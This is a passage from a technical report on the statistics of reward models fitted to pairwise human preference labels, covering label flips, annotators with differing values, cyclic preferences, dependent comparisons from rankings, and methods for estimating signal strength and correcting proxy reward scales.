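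Real flips are rarer than that, which makes them harder to identify. With a 5% flip rate, a label that contradicts a gold difference of 2 has only a 28% chance of being a flip. Otherwise, the comparison was close and went the other way by chance. The chance of a flip reaches 50% at a gold difference of 2.9, and at γ² = 5 only 19% of pairs differ by at least that much. Recovering every flip from one label per comparison requires gold differences of order log n, or about 9 for 10,000 comparisons.

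The method in the same paper nonetheless estimates a reliability weight for each comparison. It reduces the weight of labels that strongly conflict with the fitted model's predictions, or reverses those labels. The method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the logistic preference loss to the language model instead of training a separate reward model. The resulting model, trained with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, had a higher win rate than one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels.

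That result is good for choosing responses, but worrying for anyone who needs the scale of the rewards. To beat training on clean labels, the method probably has to override some labels that people gave honestly in close calls, as well as the flipped ones, which makes people look more decisive than they are. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu standardise the model's margins because the margins grow with each round of reweighting. Their consistency proof assumes a fixed number of features and a signal that grows faster than log n, so it doesn't apply when p is comparable to n and γ is about 2.

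A developer can estimate how many labels were flipped more easily than which ones, but the estimate relies on a model of the remaining labels. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) collected 3,504 labels from researchers comparing crystals by their electronic structure, and estimated that about 5% were flipped. They also found that 21% of votes disagreed with a hand-designed numerical score, and argue that mistakes cannot explain this because the rate is four times the estimated flip rate. Close calls could explain it, however, since at γ² = 5, 21% of votes would go against the gold reward itself.

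Their stronger evidence comes from ten experts who judged the same 200 pairs. In 44 of the 45 pairings of experts, the two disagreed less often than they would have if each had erred independently around the score. This pattern would also appear if some pairs were harder to judge than others, but Okabe and colleagues report that the effect is too large for that explanation. The experts seem to share a criterion that the score misses, so part of the apparent label noise is error in the score.

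#### Noisy labels in practice

A reward model's accuracy falls slowly as its training labels get noisier. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels was 84.3% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Replacing 25% of the training labels with random ones reduced accuracy to 80.4%, and replacing 50% reduced it to 75.7%. A random label is right half the time, so these replacements correspond to flip rates of roughly 12.5% and 25%. The scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect accuracy, may have shrunk much more.

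Aouad and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment with Bradley-Terry noise, which flipped 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. If the reward differences were Gaussian, this flip rate would imply a γ of about 0.9, and two such annotators would agree only 58% of the time. These labels are noisier than those in any data set in the table. The gain in gold reward still grew at the same square-root-logarithmic rate, although the fit was slightly looser. Their theory predicts the same growth with noisy labels, but only once there are more comparisons.

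Developers can also distort the scale in the other direction by collecting several votes and keeping only the majority answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes this as typical, and Lv and colleagues do it with at least three experts per pair. If one person prefers A with probability s, a majority of three prefers A with probability s²(3 − 2s), which is further from 50% than s is. At γ² = 5, a logistic fit to these majority labels would have a scale about 1.6 times too large, even with unlimited data. Developers can avoid this error by keeping the individual votes, or model it with the replica equations by using the majority probability in place of q.

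### Annotators who want different things

Suppose that half of the annotators have gold coefficients β₁ and the other half β₂, that γ² = 5 within each group, and that the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5. Each comparison goes to a random annotator. With unlimited data and Gaussian features, the fit points exactly halfway between β₁ and β₂. Its reward differences have a standard deviation of about 1.6, compared with 2.24 for either group, because disagreement between annotators looks like indecision in the pooled labels.

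This compromise has a correlation of 0.87 with each group's reward and orders 83% of pairs as each group would. More comparisons remove the sampling error around the compromise but do not bring the compromise closer to either group's reward. With limited data, the proxy's correlation with a group's reward is 0.87 times its correlation with the compromise.

When one group of annotators is larger, the fitted reward matches that group's reward more closely. If 80% of annotators belong to the first group, the fit has a correlation of 0.98 with that group's reward and 0.65 with the other's. A group with stronger preferences also has more influence than its size alone would give it, but this influence grows less than proportionally with preference strength because each label counts only once, however strong the preference behind it. Raising a group's γ from 1 to 2.24 increases its influence by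 about 53%.

The replica calculation still works if the label distribution is changed so that the label depends on two gold differences instead of one. Each group then has its own inflation factor. The harder problem is that a developer cannot tell from the labels that the groups exist. In the example with equal groups, two annotators agree 72% of the time if they belong to the same group and 60% if they do not, so random pairs of annotators agree 66% of the time. A single population with a γ of about 1.6 would produce the same agreement rate. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the types of annotator behind them, and doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

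*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. It uses MultiPref, a data set in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these. If all four annotators shared one reward with γ² = 5, close calls alone would produce a rate of about 10%, ignoring ties, so the observed rate doesn't require a conflict between experts and the crowd.

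The same data give some evidence that experts and crowdworkers differ by more than random label noise. Changing from crowdworkers to experts shifted the win rates of the six language models being compared, and the shifts had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across models. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, random label noise would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 points. Jha also finds that disagreement was no lower when the two models being compared differed more in quality, although one would expect it to be lower if the disagreements came from close calls. However, the average quality of two models is a poor guide to how much two particular responses differ in quality.

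#### Several rewards instead of one

If a single reward can only represent a compromise, one can learn several instead. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* looks for a weighted set of rewards that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of responses, the rewards that score A higher hold a share of the total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer A. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with one prompt and known preference shares. But a number of rewards of order 1/e is always enough to achieve a mean squared error of e, and removing rewards with extreme views worsens calibration only by a limited amount.

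In experiments on four data sets, sets of two to four rewards often matched the annotators' vote shares better than any single reward, and the gains tapered off at around six rewards. But the single reward in this comparison had to predict that all votes would go to one response. If all annotators shared a gold reward with γ² = 5, that reward would have a squared error of 0.064 under this rule, but no error if its predictions could be Bradley-Terry probabilities. So the results do not show that annotators hold different values. The paper says that infinitely many mixtures of annotators fit the same preference shares, and it does not claim to recover the real groups.

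Learning several rewards also makes overfitting worse. Fitting k linear heads requires estimating k times as many coefficients from the same comparisons, and the complexity term in the paper's error bound grows slightly faster than k.

Data sets with many votes per prompt, such as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, make it possible to measure the shares precisely. To separate values from close calls, one would also want the same people to answer some questions twice. (If each annotator labels many comparisons, those labels are also no longer independent of each other.)

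### Preferences that fit no reward

Cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A single person can also have cyclic preferences if different qualities stand out in different comparisons.

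The replica formulas fail here for a more basic reason than before: there is no gold reward, so the inflation factor and the reward correlation are undefined. One could still ask how far a fitted reward is from the best available one, but the equations would need a label distribution that depends on more than reward differences.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, bound how much such preferences cost. For three responses, they add up the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If a reward exists, these are reward differences and the sum is zero. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples of responses. They prove that the best reward's expected logistic loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

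(an approximation term) + triangle-curl/24.

The approximation term shrinks as the model gets larger, but the second term does not depend on the model. If every preference probability, true or predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, so neither a larger model nor more comparisons can reduce it below that amount.

The three-way cycle above shows how tight these bounds are. If the developer draws responses from A, B and C at random, the triangle-curl is 0.96. The best reward gives all three responses the same score, and its excess loss is 0.038, compared with a lower bound of about 0.018 and an upper bound of 0.040. The bounds are looser when the preferences in the cycle are stronger. If 90% of people preferred each response to the next, the excess loss would be 0.25 and the upper bound 0.40.

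The triangle-curl can be positive even without a cycle. If three responses have gold rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and 5% of the labels are flipped, the best response beats the middle one 84% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 84% of the time. For a Bradley-Terry model to fit, the best would have to beat the worst 97% of the time, but it does so only 93% of the time. The triangle-curl is therefore positive, even though a gold reward exists and the majority always prefers the better response. Pooling annotators with different values generally makes it positive too. The triangle-curl can show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but not why. Wills and colleagues leave estimating it from data to future work.

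## Comparisons that are not independent of one another

The replica calculation raises the average over one comparison to the nth power, which is valid only if the n comparisons are independent. In preference data they usually are not, because developers ask one annotator to rank several responses to the same prompt, use a response in more than one pair, and choose new pairs based on the labels they already have.

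| How comparisons are related | Assumption it breaks |
| --- | --- |
| Several pairs from one prompt, with no response in common | Feature differences are independent (they are often still uncorrelated) |
| One response in several pairs | Feature differences are uncorrelated |
| Many labels from one annotator | Label errors are independent |
| Pairs chosen because of earlier labels | Feature differences do not depend on earlier label errors |
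| Responses sampled from a policy trained on earlier labels | The same, and all comparisons come from one distribution |

Comparing two responses removes some of this dependence, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels. If the responses are independent draws from one policy, two pairs that share no response therefore have uncorrelated feature differences. The pairs are still dependent, because the prompt also affects how responses differ. For example, two answers to a coding question differ in other ways than two poems do.

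Lee and colleagues prove that this cancellation helps in a related problem, where each prompt has several responses with numerical scores. Fitting the differences between scores, rather than the scores themselves, removes the error caused by effects that depend only on the prompt. However, differencing can raise the variance if responses to the same prompt vary little in some directions. When the developer chooses from a finite list of candidate rewards, one term in Lee and colleagues' error bound shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, so more responses per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts.

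### Four responses, six pairs, three differences

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C and D, and the developer splits the ranking into six pairs. If z_AB is the feature difference between A and B, then z_AC = z_AB + z_BC, and similar sums give the other non-adjacent pairs, so the six differences have rank three. In general, k responses give k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k − 1 linearly independent differences. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the differences from one reference item in each ranking, and uses this reduction to decide when ranking data can identify a model's coefficients.

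The dimension ratio κ can be badly wrong if it is computed from the number of pairs. With 500 prompts, nine ranked responses per prompt and a linear head with 4,096 weights, there are 18,000 pairs, so κ appears to be 0.23, well below the separability threshold of about 0.33 at γ² = 5. But only 4,000 of the differences are independent, which is fewer than the number of weights. Some choice of weights can therefore reproduce any set of rankings exactly, so the unpenalised fit diverges.

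Rankings are still common in training data. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), 35.1% of the 436,000 training samples contain more than two ranked responses.

Preference data can be drawn as a comparison graph, with a node for each response and an edge for each comparison. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) studies the Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for every item and no features. The error in the estimated score difference between two items depends on their effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between them if every comparison is a wire. Comparisons between items with similar scores act as the wires with the least resistance, because their labels carry the most information about the score difference.

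If four responses A, B, C and D are of similar quality, each comparison can be treated as a resistor with resistance 1. The variance of the estimated difference in quality between two responses is then proportional to the resistance between them. If independent annotators label only A–B, B–C and C–D, the resistance between A and D is 3. If they label all six pairs, it is 1/2, so twice as many labels reduce the variance by a factor of six. This calculation requires six separate judgements, so it doesn't apply to six pairs derived from one ranking.

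The graph also shows whether the scores are finite. They are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. A single ranking never satisfies this condition, because its top response never loses. No edges connect responses to different prompts, so a reward model can combine information across prompts only through shared features.

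Chen also considers graphs in which only nearby items are compared, as when a developer collects only comparisons between items of similar quality. If n items lie on a line and each is compared with neighbours up to distance r, then items far apart are almost as easy to compare as neighbours once r is about √n. For 10,000 items, that means comparing each with roughly its 100 nearest neighbours on either side.

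### Overfitting in InstructGPT's reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports a practical case of this problem. For each prompt, annotators ranked four to nine responses, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Their explanation is that each of a prompt's k responses was used in up to k − 1 separate gradient updates, so one pass repeated the data much as several passes would.

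They then put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy and loss on validation data. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each response only once.

Grouping the pairs does not add information to the rankings. For a linear head trained to the minimum of its loss, grouping matters only because the averaging changes how much weight each prompt gets, since the minimum does not depend on the order of the updates. Grouping probably helped InstructGPT as early stopping does, by limiting how closely training could fit each response. A developer who groups pairs should still not count them as independent when calculating κ.

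### Ridge regression with correlated samples

Atanasov and colleagues extend the exact theory of ridge regression to dependent data. The model is still yᵢ = β·zᵢ + εᵢ with Gaussian features, but two n × n matrices describe how the comparisons are related. The covariance between feature a of comparison i and feature b of comparison j is KᵢⱼC_ab, where C is the feature covariance and K is the sample correlation matrix (not the KL budget). The covariance between the label errors εᵢ and εⱼ is vK′ᵢⱼ, where K′ is the noise correlation matrix. Both K and K′ have an average diagonal entry of 1, and for independent data both are the identity matrix I.

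Let a₁, …, aₙ be the eigenvalues of K. Each belongs to a pattern of values across the comparisons, and a large eigenvalue marks a pattern that related comparisons share. On average, the fit absorbs a fraction aᵢ/(aᵢ + μ) of whatever the labels contain along pattern i, noise included. The number μ is the solution of

(1/n) ∑ᵢ aᵢ/(aᵢ + μ) = κd₁,

where κd₁ is again the effective number of parameters per comparison.

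Ordinary GCV assumes that the fit absorbs every pattern equally. If K′ = K, the noise is concentrated in the patterns that the fit absorbs most, so the training residuals contain less noise than GCV assumes. The leave-one-out argument for GCV also fails, because related comparisons that share some of the removed comparison's noise remain in the training data.

The corrected estimator, which Atanasov and colleagues call CorrGCV, can be rearranged as

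test error ≈ training error / [(1/n) ∑ᵢ aᵢμ²/(aᵢ + μ)²], if K′ = K.

For independent data, every aᵢ is 1 and the denominator is (1 − κd₁)², as in ordinary GCV. For any other K the denominator is smaller, so ordinary GCV underestimates the test error. Like GCV, CorrGCV doesn't require β or v, but it does require the eigenvalues of K.

They tested CorrGCV on simulated sequences in which samples t and s had correlation exp(−|t − s|/ξ). With ξ = 0.01, the samples were practically independent, and all the estimators agreed with the measured test error. With ξ = 100, ordinary GCV underestimated the error, and an older correction designed only for correlated noise overestimated it. Only CorrGCV matched the measured error, and only it found the best ridge penalty.

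These correlations change the size of the error but not the exponent of a power-law learning curve. Rankings should behave the same way if the number of responses per prompt stays fixed, since the number of independent differences then grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

#### When noise and features have different correlations

Training error and test error each have a part due to signal and a part due to noise. When K′ = K, both parts grow by the same factor from training to test, so the developer can multiply the total training error by that factor to get the test error. When K′ differs from K, the two parts grow by different factors, so the correct multiplier depends on how much of the training error is due to noise, which the developer cannot determine from the training error alone. A change in the feature covariance between training and test data causes the same problem.

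If K′ is known, knowing the noise level v would be enough to separate the two parts. For an unpenalised fit with fewer parameters than independent differences, v does not have to be known in advance, because the fit has no signal part and its training error determines v.

In the simulations, strongly correlated features flattened the double descent peak when the noise had matching correlations, but made it much higher when the noise was independent. With more parameters than comparisons and no penalty, independent noise multiplies the noise part of the error by the average diagonal entry of K⁻¹, which is about 100 at ξ = 100.

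Independent noise isn't always worse, however. With far more comparisons than parameters and no penalty, a short calculation gives

excess error ≈ κv × (1/n) ∑ᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ.

The sum measures how much the two kinds of correlation overlap. If the noise is independent, only the diagonal terms remain and the excess error is κv, as for independent data. If the features are uncorrelated, correlation in the noise does not increase the excess error. Atanasov and colleagues find that this second result holds at every κ.

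Rankings illustrate how much the results depend on the noise. Suppose there are 2,500 prompts with four responses each and a head with 4,096 weights. Pairs that share a response have feature differences with a correlation of ±½, and K has the eigenvalue 2 for half of its patterns and 0 for the rest. In one version, the annotator forms a single noisy score for each response and reports the differences between scores, so K′ = K. In the other, a different annotator judges each of the six pairs, so K′ = I. The table gives unpublished results, calculated by applying the formulas to an unpenalised fit with squared error.

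| | One noisy score per response (K′ = K) | Six separate judgements (K′ = I) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training error | 0.45v | 0.73v |
| Ordinary GCV | 0.86v | 1.38v |
| CorrGCV | 2.20v | 3.53v |
| Actual test error | 2.20v | 1.60v |

When each response gets one score, ordinary GCV estimates a test error of 0.86v, which is too low because even the gold reward has a test error of v on new comparisons. The estimate is the average error on one held-out pair when the other five pairs from its prompt stay in the training data. CorrGCV is exact in this case, and reduces to ordinary GCV with three comparisons per prompt instead of six. When each pair is judged separately, however, CorrGCV is too high by a factor of 2.2, so ordinary GCV is the better choice.

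A validation set of randomly chosen pairs is misleading for the same reason. Atanasov and colleagues calculate how much a test sample's error falls when the sample is correlated with the training data. The correlation multiplies the error by approximately 1 − ρ_test, where ρ_test is the share of the test sample's variance that the training samples predict. In a sequence with ξ = 100, a test sample five steps after the training data has a ρ_test of about 0.90, so its error looks roughly ten times too small. Developers can avoid this with preference data by holding out whole prompts.

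### Which assumptions preference data satisfies

The analysis assumes that the sample correlations are known. This assumption is easier to meet for preference data than for most time series. If responses are independent draws, a developer can write down the correlation matrix K from a list of which response appears in which pair.

Atanasov and colleagues assume that every comparison has the same feature covariance, up to scale. This assumption is doubtful because coding answers may vary in different directions from poems. A matrix K can make two comparisons similar, but it cannot represent that difference. They mention this as a limitation of their model.

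The noise has the same correlations as the features if annotators rate each response separately with independent errors and the developer regresses the differences between ratings, as in the pairwise method that Lee and colleagues study. This is not true of binary labels, even when they come from a ranking. If all responses are equally good, every ranking is equally likely, so A beats both B and C a third of the time. The label errors of A–B and A–C then have a correlation of ⅓, while their feature differences have a correlation of ½.

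When κ is small, one can still calculate how many independent comparisons such a ranking is equivalent to. Each of its six pairs shares a response with four others, so the sum in the overlap formula is 1 + 4 × ½ × ⅓ = 5/3 per pair. The six pairs therefore reduce the error as much as 6 ÷ (5/3) = 3.6 independent comparisons would. For k responses the sum is (k + 1)/3, so the 36 pairs from nine responses are equivalent to 10.8 independent comparisons.

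By this measure, a ranking of nine responses should get three times the weight of a ranking of four. Counting all pairs equally gives it six times the weight, and InstructGPT's averaging gives both rankings the same weight.

**Annotators' habits almost certainly add other correlations.** An annotator who tends to pick whichever response appears first makes related errors on hundreds of prompts whose feature differences are unrelated, so K′ has large entries where K has zeros. If no response appears in more than one pair, this kind of noise is harmless on average, because K is close to the identity. But if the data also contain several pairs per prompt, K and K′ differ both from the identity and from each other, and no general correction exists for that case.

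Assigning the pairs from each prompt to different annotators would reduce the overlap between K and K′, and therefore the error when κ is small, but it would not make CorrGCV valid, as the second column of the table shows. It would also cost more, since one annotator can rank four responses in less total time than six annotators need to read two each.

An annotator's habit that depends on the responses, such as an unusual liking for long answers, breaks the theory in another way, because it makes the label errors depend on the features, and the theory assumes that the two are independent. Suppose that annotators' personal rewards differ from the average person's with a variance of 1. If 40 annotators each label an equal share of the data, the pooled reward has an error of about 1/40 from these differences. With four annotators, the error is 1/4. Only adding annotators would reduce this error,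 however many comparisons each one labels.

InstructGPT gives some evidence of this dependence. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of annotators in the held-out group with 69.6%. The gap is small, and some of it may be ordinary overfitting if the first figure includes comparisons used in training.

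Estimating K′ is harder than writing down K. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify correlations in people's preferences between responses, but that choices of the best of three responses can. Splitting rankings into pairs without recording which pairs belong together therefore loses the information needed for a correction.

### From squared error to the logistic loss

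The CorrGCV result is for squared error, so applying it to a reward model trained with the logistic loss is a conjecture. The closest result for the logistic loss comes from Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*. They prove that Gaussian universality still holds for the training and test errors of penalised logistic regression when the data come in independent blocks of fixed size, with dependence inside each block. Dependence within a block therefore affects those errors only through the covariances. Similar results hold when samples depend only on near neighbours in a sequence, and for some sequences in which dependence fades with distance.

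If comparisons in a block are dependent but uncorrelated, the limiting error is the same as for independent comparisons. Several pairs from one prompt that share no response could satisfy this condition, and the earlier logistic formulas would then apply unchanged. This result mainly requires the reward differences in a block to look jointly Gaussian, which again rules out mixing near-duplicate pairs with very different ones.

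Randomising the order of responses does not make overlapping pairs uncorrelated in the sense that matters. On average over random orders, the feature differences of A–B and A–C have zero correlation. But swapping the two responses in a pair and reversing the label leaves the fit unchanged, so the randomisation cannot have removed any dependence. (The joint distribution is also no longer Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't apply.)

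Mallory and colleagues extend the Gaussian comparison method to correlated data whose covariance is a sum of a few terms, each with one matrix for the samples and one for the features. A data set of rankings needs only one such term if all prompts have the same feature covariance. A data set of coding and poetry prompts with different feature covariances would need two, which Atanasov and colleagues' model does not allow.

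They derive a system of ten scalar equations for data augmentation, in which a developer adds altered copies of each sample with the original label. Like the pairs from a ranking, the copies add rows without adding independent labels. The system reduces to the equations of Salehi and colleagues when there are no copies. In simulations with 200 original samples and 500 features, shuffling all the interchangeable features lowered the test error, and more copies lowered it further. Shuffling only 80% of them had almost no effect.

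This only partly closes the gap. The equations require the size of the true coefficients to predict the test error, whereas CorrGCV estimates the test error from the data. The block size must also stay fixed as the data set grows. But with InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators, a block containing all of one annotator's labels would hold about a fortieth of the data, however large the data set became. Maleki and colleagues describe extending exact high-dimensional theory to more realistic data as one of the field's central open problems.

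### Data collected in response to earlier labels

Many developers collect preferences in rounds. After each round, they may choose pairs that are hard for the current reward model, or sample new responses from a policy trained on that reward model. No fixed K and K′ can describe such data, because earlier label errors affect which comparisons are collected later.

Suppose, for example, that a feature has a true weight of zero, and that each comparison gives an independent estimate of the weight with standard normal error. The developer collects one comparison and stops if the estimate is positive, but otherwise collects a second and averages the two. The final estimate is 0.20 on average instead of zero. Although the two errors are independent, the estimate is biased upward because the developer averages the first estimate with new data only when it is negative.

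Using labels to select comparisons does more damage, because the remaining labels no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer A to B, and the reward model also prefers A. If the developer keeps only the comparisons that the model gets wrong, every remaining label for this pair favours B. If the developer instead chooses pairs before seeing their labels, each new label still has the correct probability given everything that came before.

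Once the first round is over, the trained policy is fixed. If the developer then draws fresh prompts, samples two responses to each from this policy and collects one label per pair, the new comparisons are independent of each other given the first round. The formulas therefore apply to a reward model fitted to the new round alone, provided its features are frozen and don't depend on the new labels. They predict the model's error on that policy's responses.

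Using only the last round leaves a smaller data set. With 4,096 weights and three rounds of 20,000 comparisons, κ is 0.07 for the pooled data and 0.20 for the last round. Pooling would probably give a better reward model, especially because new comparisons tend to cover responses that the earlier proxy overrated and can correct those errors, but the formulas would not predict how much better. The mixing results of Mallory and colleagues do not help here because they require dependence to fade, and errors from the first round can affect every later one.

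Some methods combine these problems. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model repeatedly ranks sets of three to five observations sampled uniformly from a buffer. One variant splits each ranking into all its pairs, while another fits the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. Uniform sampling avoids choosing pairs because of earlier labels, but the observations still depend on those labels if the buffer contains the behaviour of a policy trained on them. Fitting whole rankings accounts for the dependence within each ranking but not between rounds.

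## Estimating the correction from the preference data alone

To use the equations for α⋆, σ⋆ and b, a developer needs an estimate of the signal strength γ. Annotator agreement provides one, but it requires a second label on some comparisons. Statisticians have also found several ways to estimate γ from the comparisons used to train the model. They designed these methods for logistic regression in general, so a reward head requires a few adjustments.

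### Getting γ from the comparisons

Sur and Candès read γ off the separability threshold. The threshold falls as γ grows, and discarding comparisons raises κ while leaving γ alone. Their method, ProbeFrontier, has four steps:

1. Choose a fine grid of ratios between the actual κ and 1/2.
2. For each ratio, draw a random subsample of the matching size and run a linear programme to check whether some coefficients rank every comparison in it correctly.
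3. Repeat this many times and find the ratio at which half of the subsamples are separable.
4. Take the γ whose theoretical threshold equals that ratio.

At γ² = 5 and κ = 0.2, this happens when about 60% of the comparisons are left. In 6,000 simulated data sets with κ = 0.1, the average estimate of γ was 2.277, against a true value of 2.236. The error hardly matters for the correction, since the estimated inflation factor averaged 1.170 and the true one is 1.168. On a single data set with κ = 0.2, ProbeFrontier gave 1.511 instead of 1.499. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since trying every ratio takes about 20,000 linear programmes with the grid spacing of 0.001 and 50 subsamples per ratio that Sur and Candès used at κ = 0.1.

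*SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues, 2021) starts from η², the variance of the proxy reward differences on new comparisons, which is easier to estimate than γ. Because η² = α⋆²γ² + κσ⋆², knowing η² adds a fourth equation to the three for logistic regression, which is enough to solve for γ as well.

The variance of the proxy differences on the training comparisons is a biased estimate of η², because the fit has already adapted to those comparisons. Refitting the model n times, each time without one comparison, would remove the bias but takes far too long. SLOE (the Signal Strength Leave-One-Out Estimator) approximates all n refits from the original fit. If t is the trained model's reward difference for a comparison, preferred minus rejected, then the difference it would have predicted without that comparison is about

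P ≈ t − χᵢ s(−t), with χᵢ = uᵢ/(1 − s(t)s(−t)uᵢ).

Here uᵢ = zᵢ·H⁻¹zᵢ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. This reverses the proximal step from the logistic theory, with a separate χ for each comparison. The developer inverts H once, computes every P and takes their variance.

The published formula subtracts the square of the average P from the average of P². For preference data, the estimate should use the average of P² without this subtraction. Many preference data sets store the preferred response first, which makes the average P well above zero. At γ² = 5 and κ = 0.2, subtracting its square would understate η² by about 28%.

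Yadlowsky and colleagues proved that SLOE converges to η² for Gaussian features whenever the unpenalised fit exists. In simulations with 4,000 observations, they also used it to build 90% confidence intervals for the true outcome probabilities. These intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time at every practical κ and γ, while standard intervals began to fail once κ passed 0.05. SLOE was 10 times faster than ProbeFrontier on small data sets and 100 times faster above roughly 3,000 observations.

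There is an even simpler way to measure η² for a reward model, because the definition of η² involves no labels. A developer can sample fresh pairs of responses using the policy and prompts that produced the original data, score them, and take the variance of the difference in score within each pair. SLOE is still useful when that policy or those prompts are no longer available.

Massa, Jonker and Coolen (2023), in *Correction of Overfitting Bias via Leave One Out Theory*, rederive the replica equations without replicas and then invert them. They keep the biased training variance and calculate its limit. In this report's notation, the average of t² over the training comparisons tends to α⋆²γ² + (1 − κ)κσ⋆². Solving this together with the other equations gives γ and α⋆, and dividing the fitted coefficients by α⋆ removes their bias.

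Their evidence for the logistic case is weaker than for the other two methods. They show histograms of 500 simulated fits, in which the corrected coefficients centre on the true values, but give no error figures. At least one of the stated settings is probably mislabelled, because they include κ = 0.5, where no finite fit exists according to Candès and Sur's threshold. Massa and colleagues also report convergence problems at values of κ well below the threshold.

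#### When the labels are separable

None of these methods works if the full data set is separable, which is a real possibility for a head with 4,096 weights and 10,000 comparisons. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (Sterzinger, 2026) covers this case. Its penalty pulls each label towards a prior guess. If the guess is 50%, this is known in machine learning as label smoothing, and the fitted weights are finite whenever the features are linearly independent across the comparisons.

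Sterzinger points out that SLOE can fail for such fits even though η² is still well defined, because different values of γ can produce the same η². The proposed alternative estimates γ from the labels and features directly, before any fitting. Without an intercept, it comes down to one average. Rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated with unit variance, and let d be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. If labels were coin flips, the d vectors of two different comparisons would have an average inner product of zero. Informative labels make both vectors lean towards the gold coefficients, and the average becomes

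(2γ × average of s(G)s(−G))²,

where G is again the gold difference. The developer sets this equal to the observed average and solves for γ. Rescaling requires the covariance matrix of the features, but unlabelled pairs can supply that too.

Sterzinger proves that the estimate converges to γ for Gaussian features, but the estimate is probably noisier than ProbeFrontier. A rough calculation for 4,000 comparisons and 800 features gives a standard error of about 0.15 at γ = 2.24. Strong signals are especially hard to tell apart, because the average inner product never exceeds 0.64 however large γ is.

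Given γ, the theory for smoothed fits seems to hold beyond the threshold. *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression* (2023) reports simulations in which 4.5% to 5.3% of the corrected test statistics fell below the normal distribution's 5% point for κ between 0.2 and 0.6.

The table shows what each method would measure at γ² = 5 and κ = 0.2. These values come from the formulas, not from published experiments.

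| Method | What it measures | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProbeFrontier | Ratio at which half of subsamples are separable | 0.33 |
| SLOE, or scoring unlabelled pairs | Variance of proxy differences on new comparisons | 15.7 |
| Massa and colleagues | Average squared proxy difference in training | 14.8 |
| Sterzinger | Average inner product of two d vectors | 0.40 |

### Three corrections for a proxy difference of 3

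Suppose γ² = 5, κ = 0.2, and the reward model scores A three points above B. Taken at face value, the three-point gap means that 95% of annotators would prefer A.

Dividing a proxy difference of 3 by α⋆ = 1.499 gives 2.0. Sur and Candès use this correction, which makes the coefficients unbiased. For a fixed pair with a gold difference of 2.0, the proxy difference would average 3.0 over reward models trained on many different data sets.

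Multiplying a proxy difference of 3 by b gives 3 × 0.476 ≈ 1.4. This is the average gold difference over all pairs to which the trained model, held fixed, gives a difference of 3. The average is below 3 because a high proxy difference is partly due to chance.

The second correction is needed when the reward will be maximised. Optimisation selects responses for their high proxy reward, so the correction should give the expected gold reward for a given proxy reward. Dividing by α⋆ is better for questions about the coefficients themselves, such as how much weight annotators give to length.

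**An error bar** describes how far off the answer may be for one particular pair. Yadlowsky and colleagues give the standard error of a single prediction, which for the unbiased estimate β̂·z/α⋆ is

σ⋆|z|/(α⋆√n),

with the features rescaled as before to be uncorrelated with unit variance. For a pair of typical length this is 1.4, so the 90% interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.3. A pair whose feature difference is twice as long gets an interval twice as wide. Since rewards are defined only up to a constant for each prompt, an error bar on one response has to mean an error bar on its difference from some reference response.

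This interval contains the true value 90% of the time for pairs chosen without regard to their score. For pairs chosen because they score highly, its centre is too high, for the same reason that 2.0 is. Sterzinger derives the distribution of the gold difference given the proxy difference, which is the right one for those pairs. For a proxy difference of 3, it is Gaussian with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so there is about a 12% chance that B is the better response.

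Unlike the first two corrections, error bars can change the ranking of responses if the developer subtracts a multiple of them from the rewards, because this lowers the rewards of unusual responses the most.

### Would a held-out set do just as well?

A practitioner can estimate the correction from held-out comparisons without using the replica method, assuming Gaussian features or estimating γ. They fit a single number τ so that s(τ × proxy difference) matches the held-out labels as well as possible, then multiply all rewards by τ. This is temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling without the offset.

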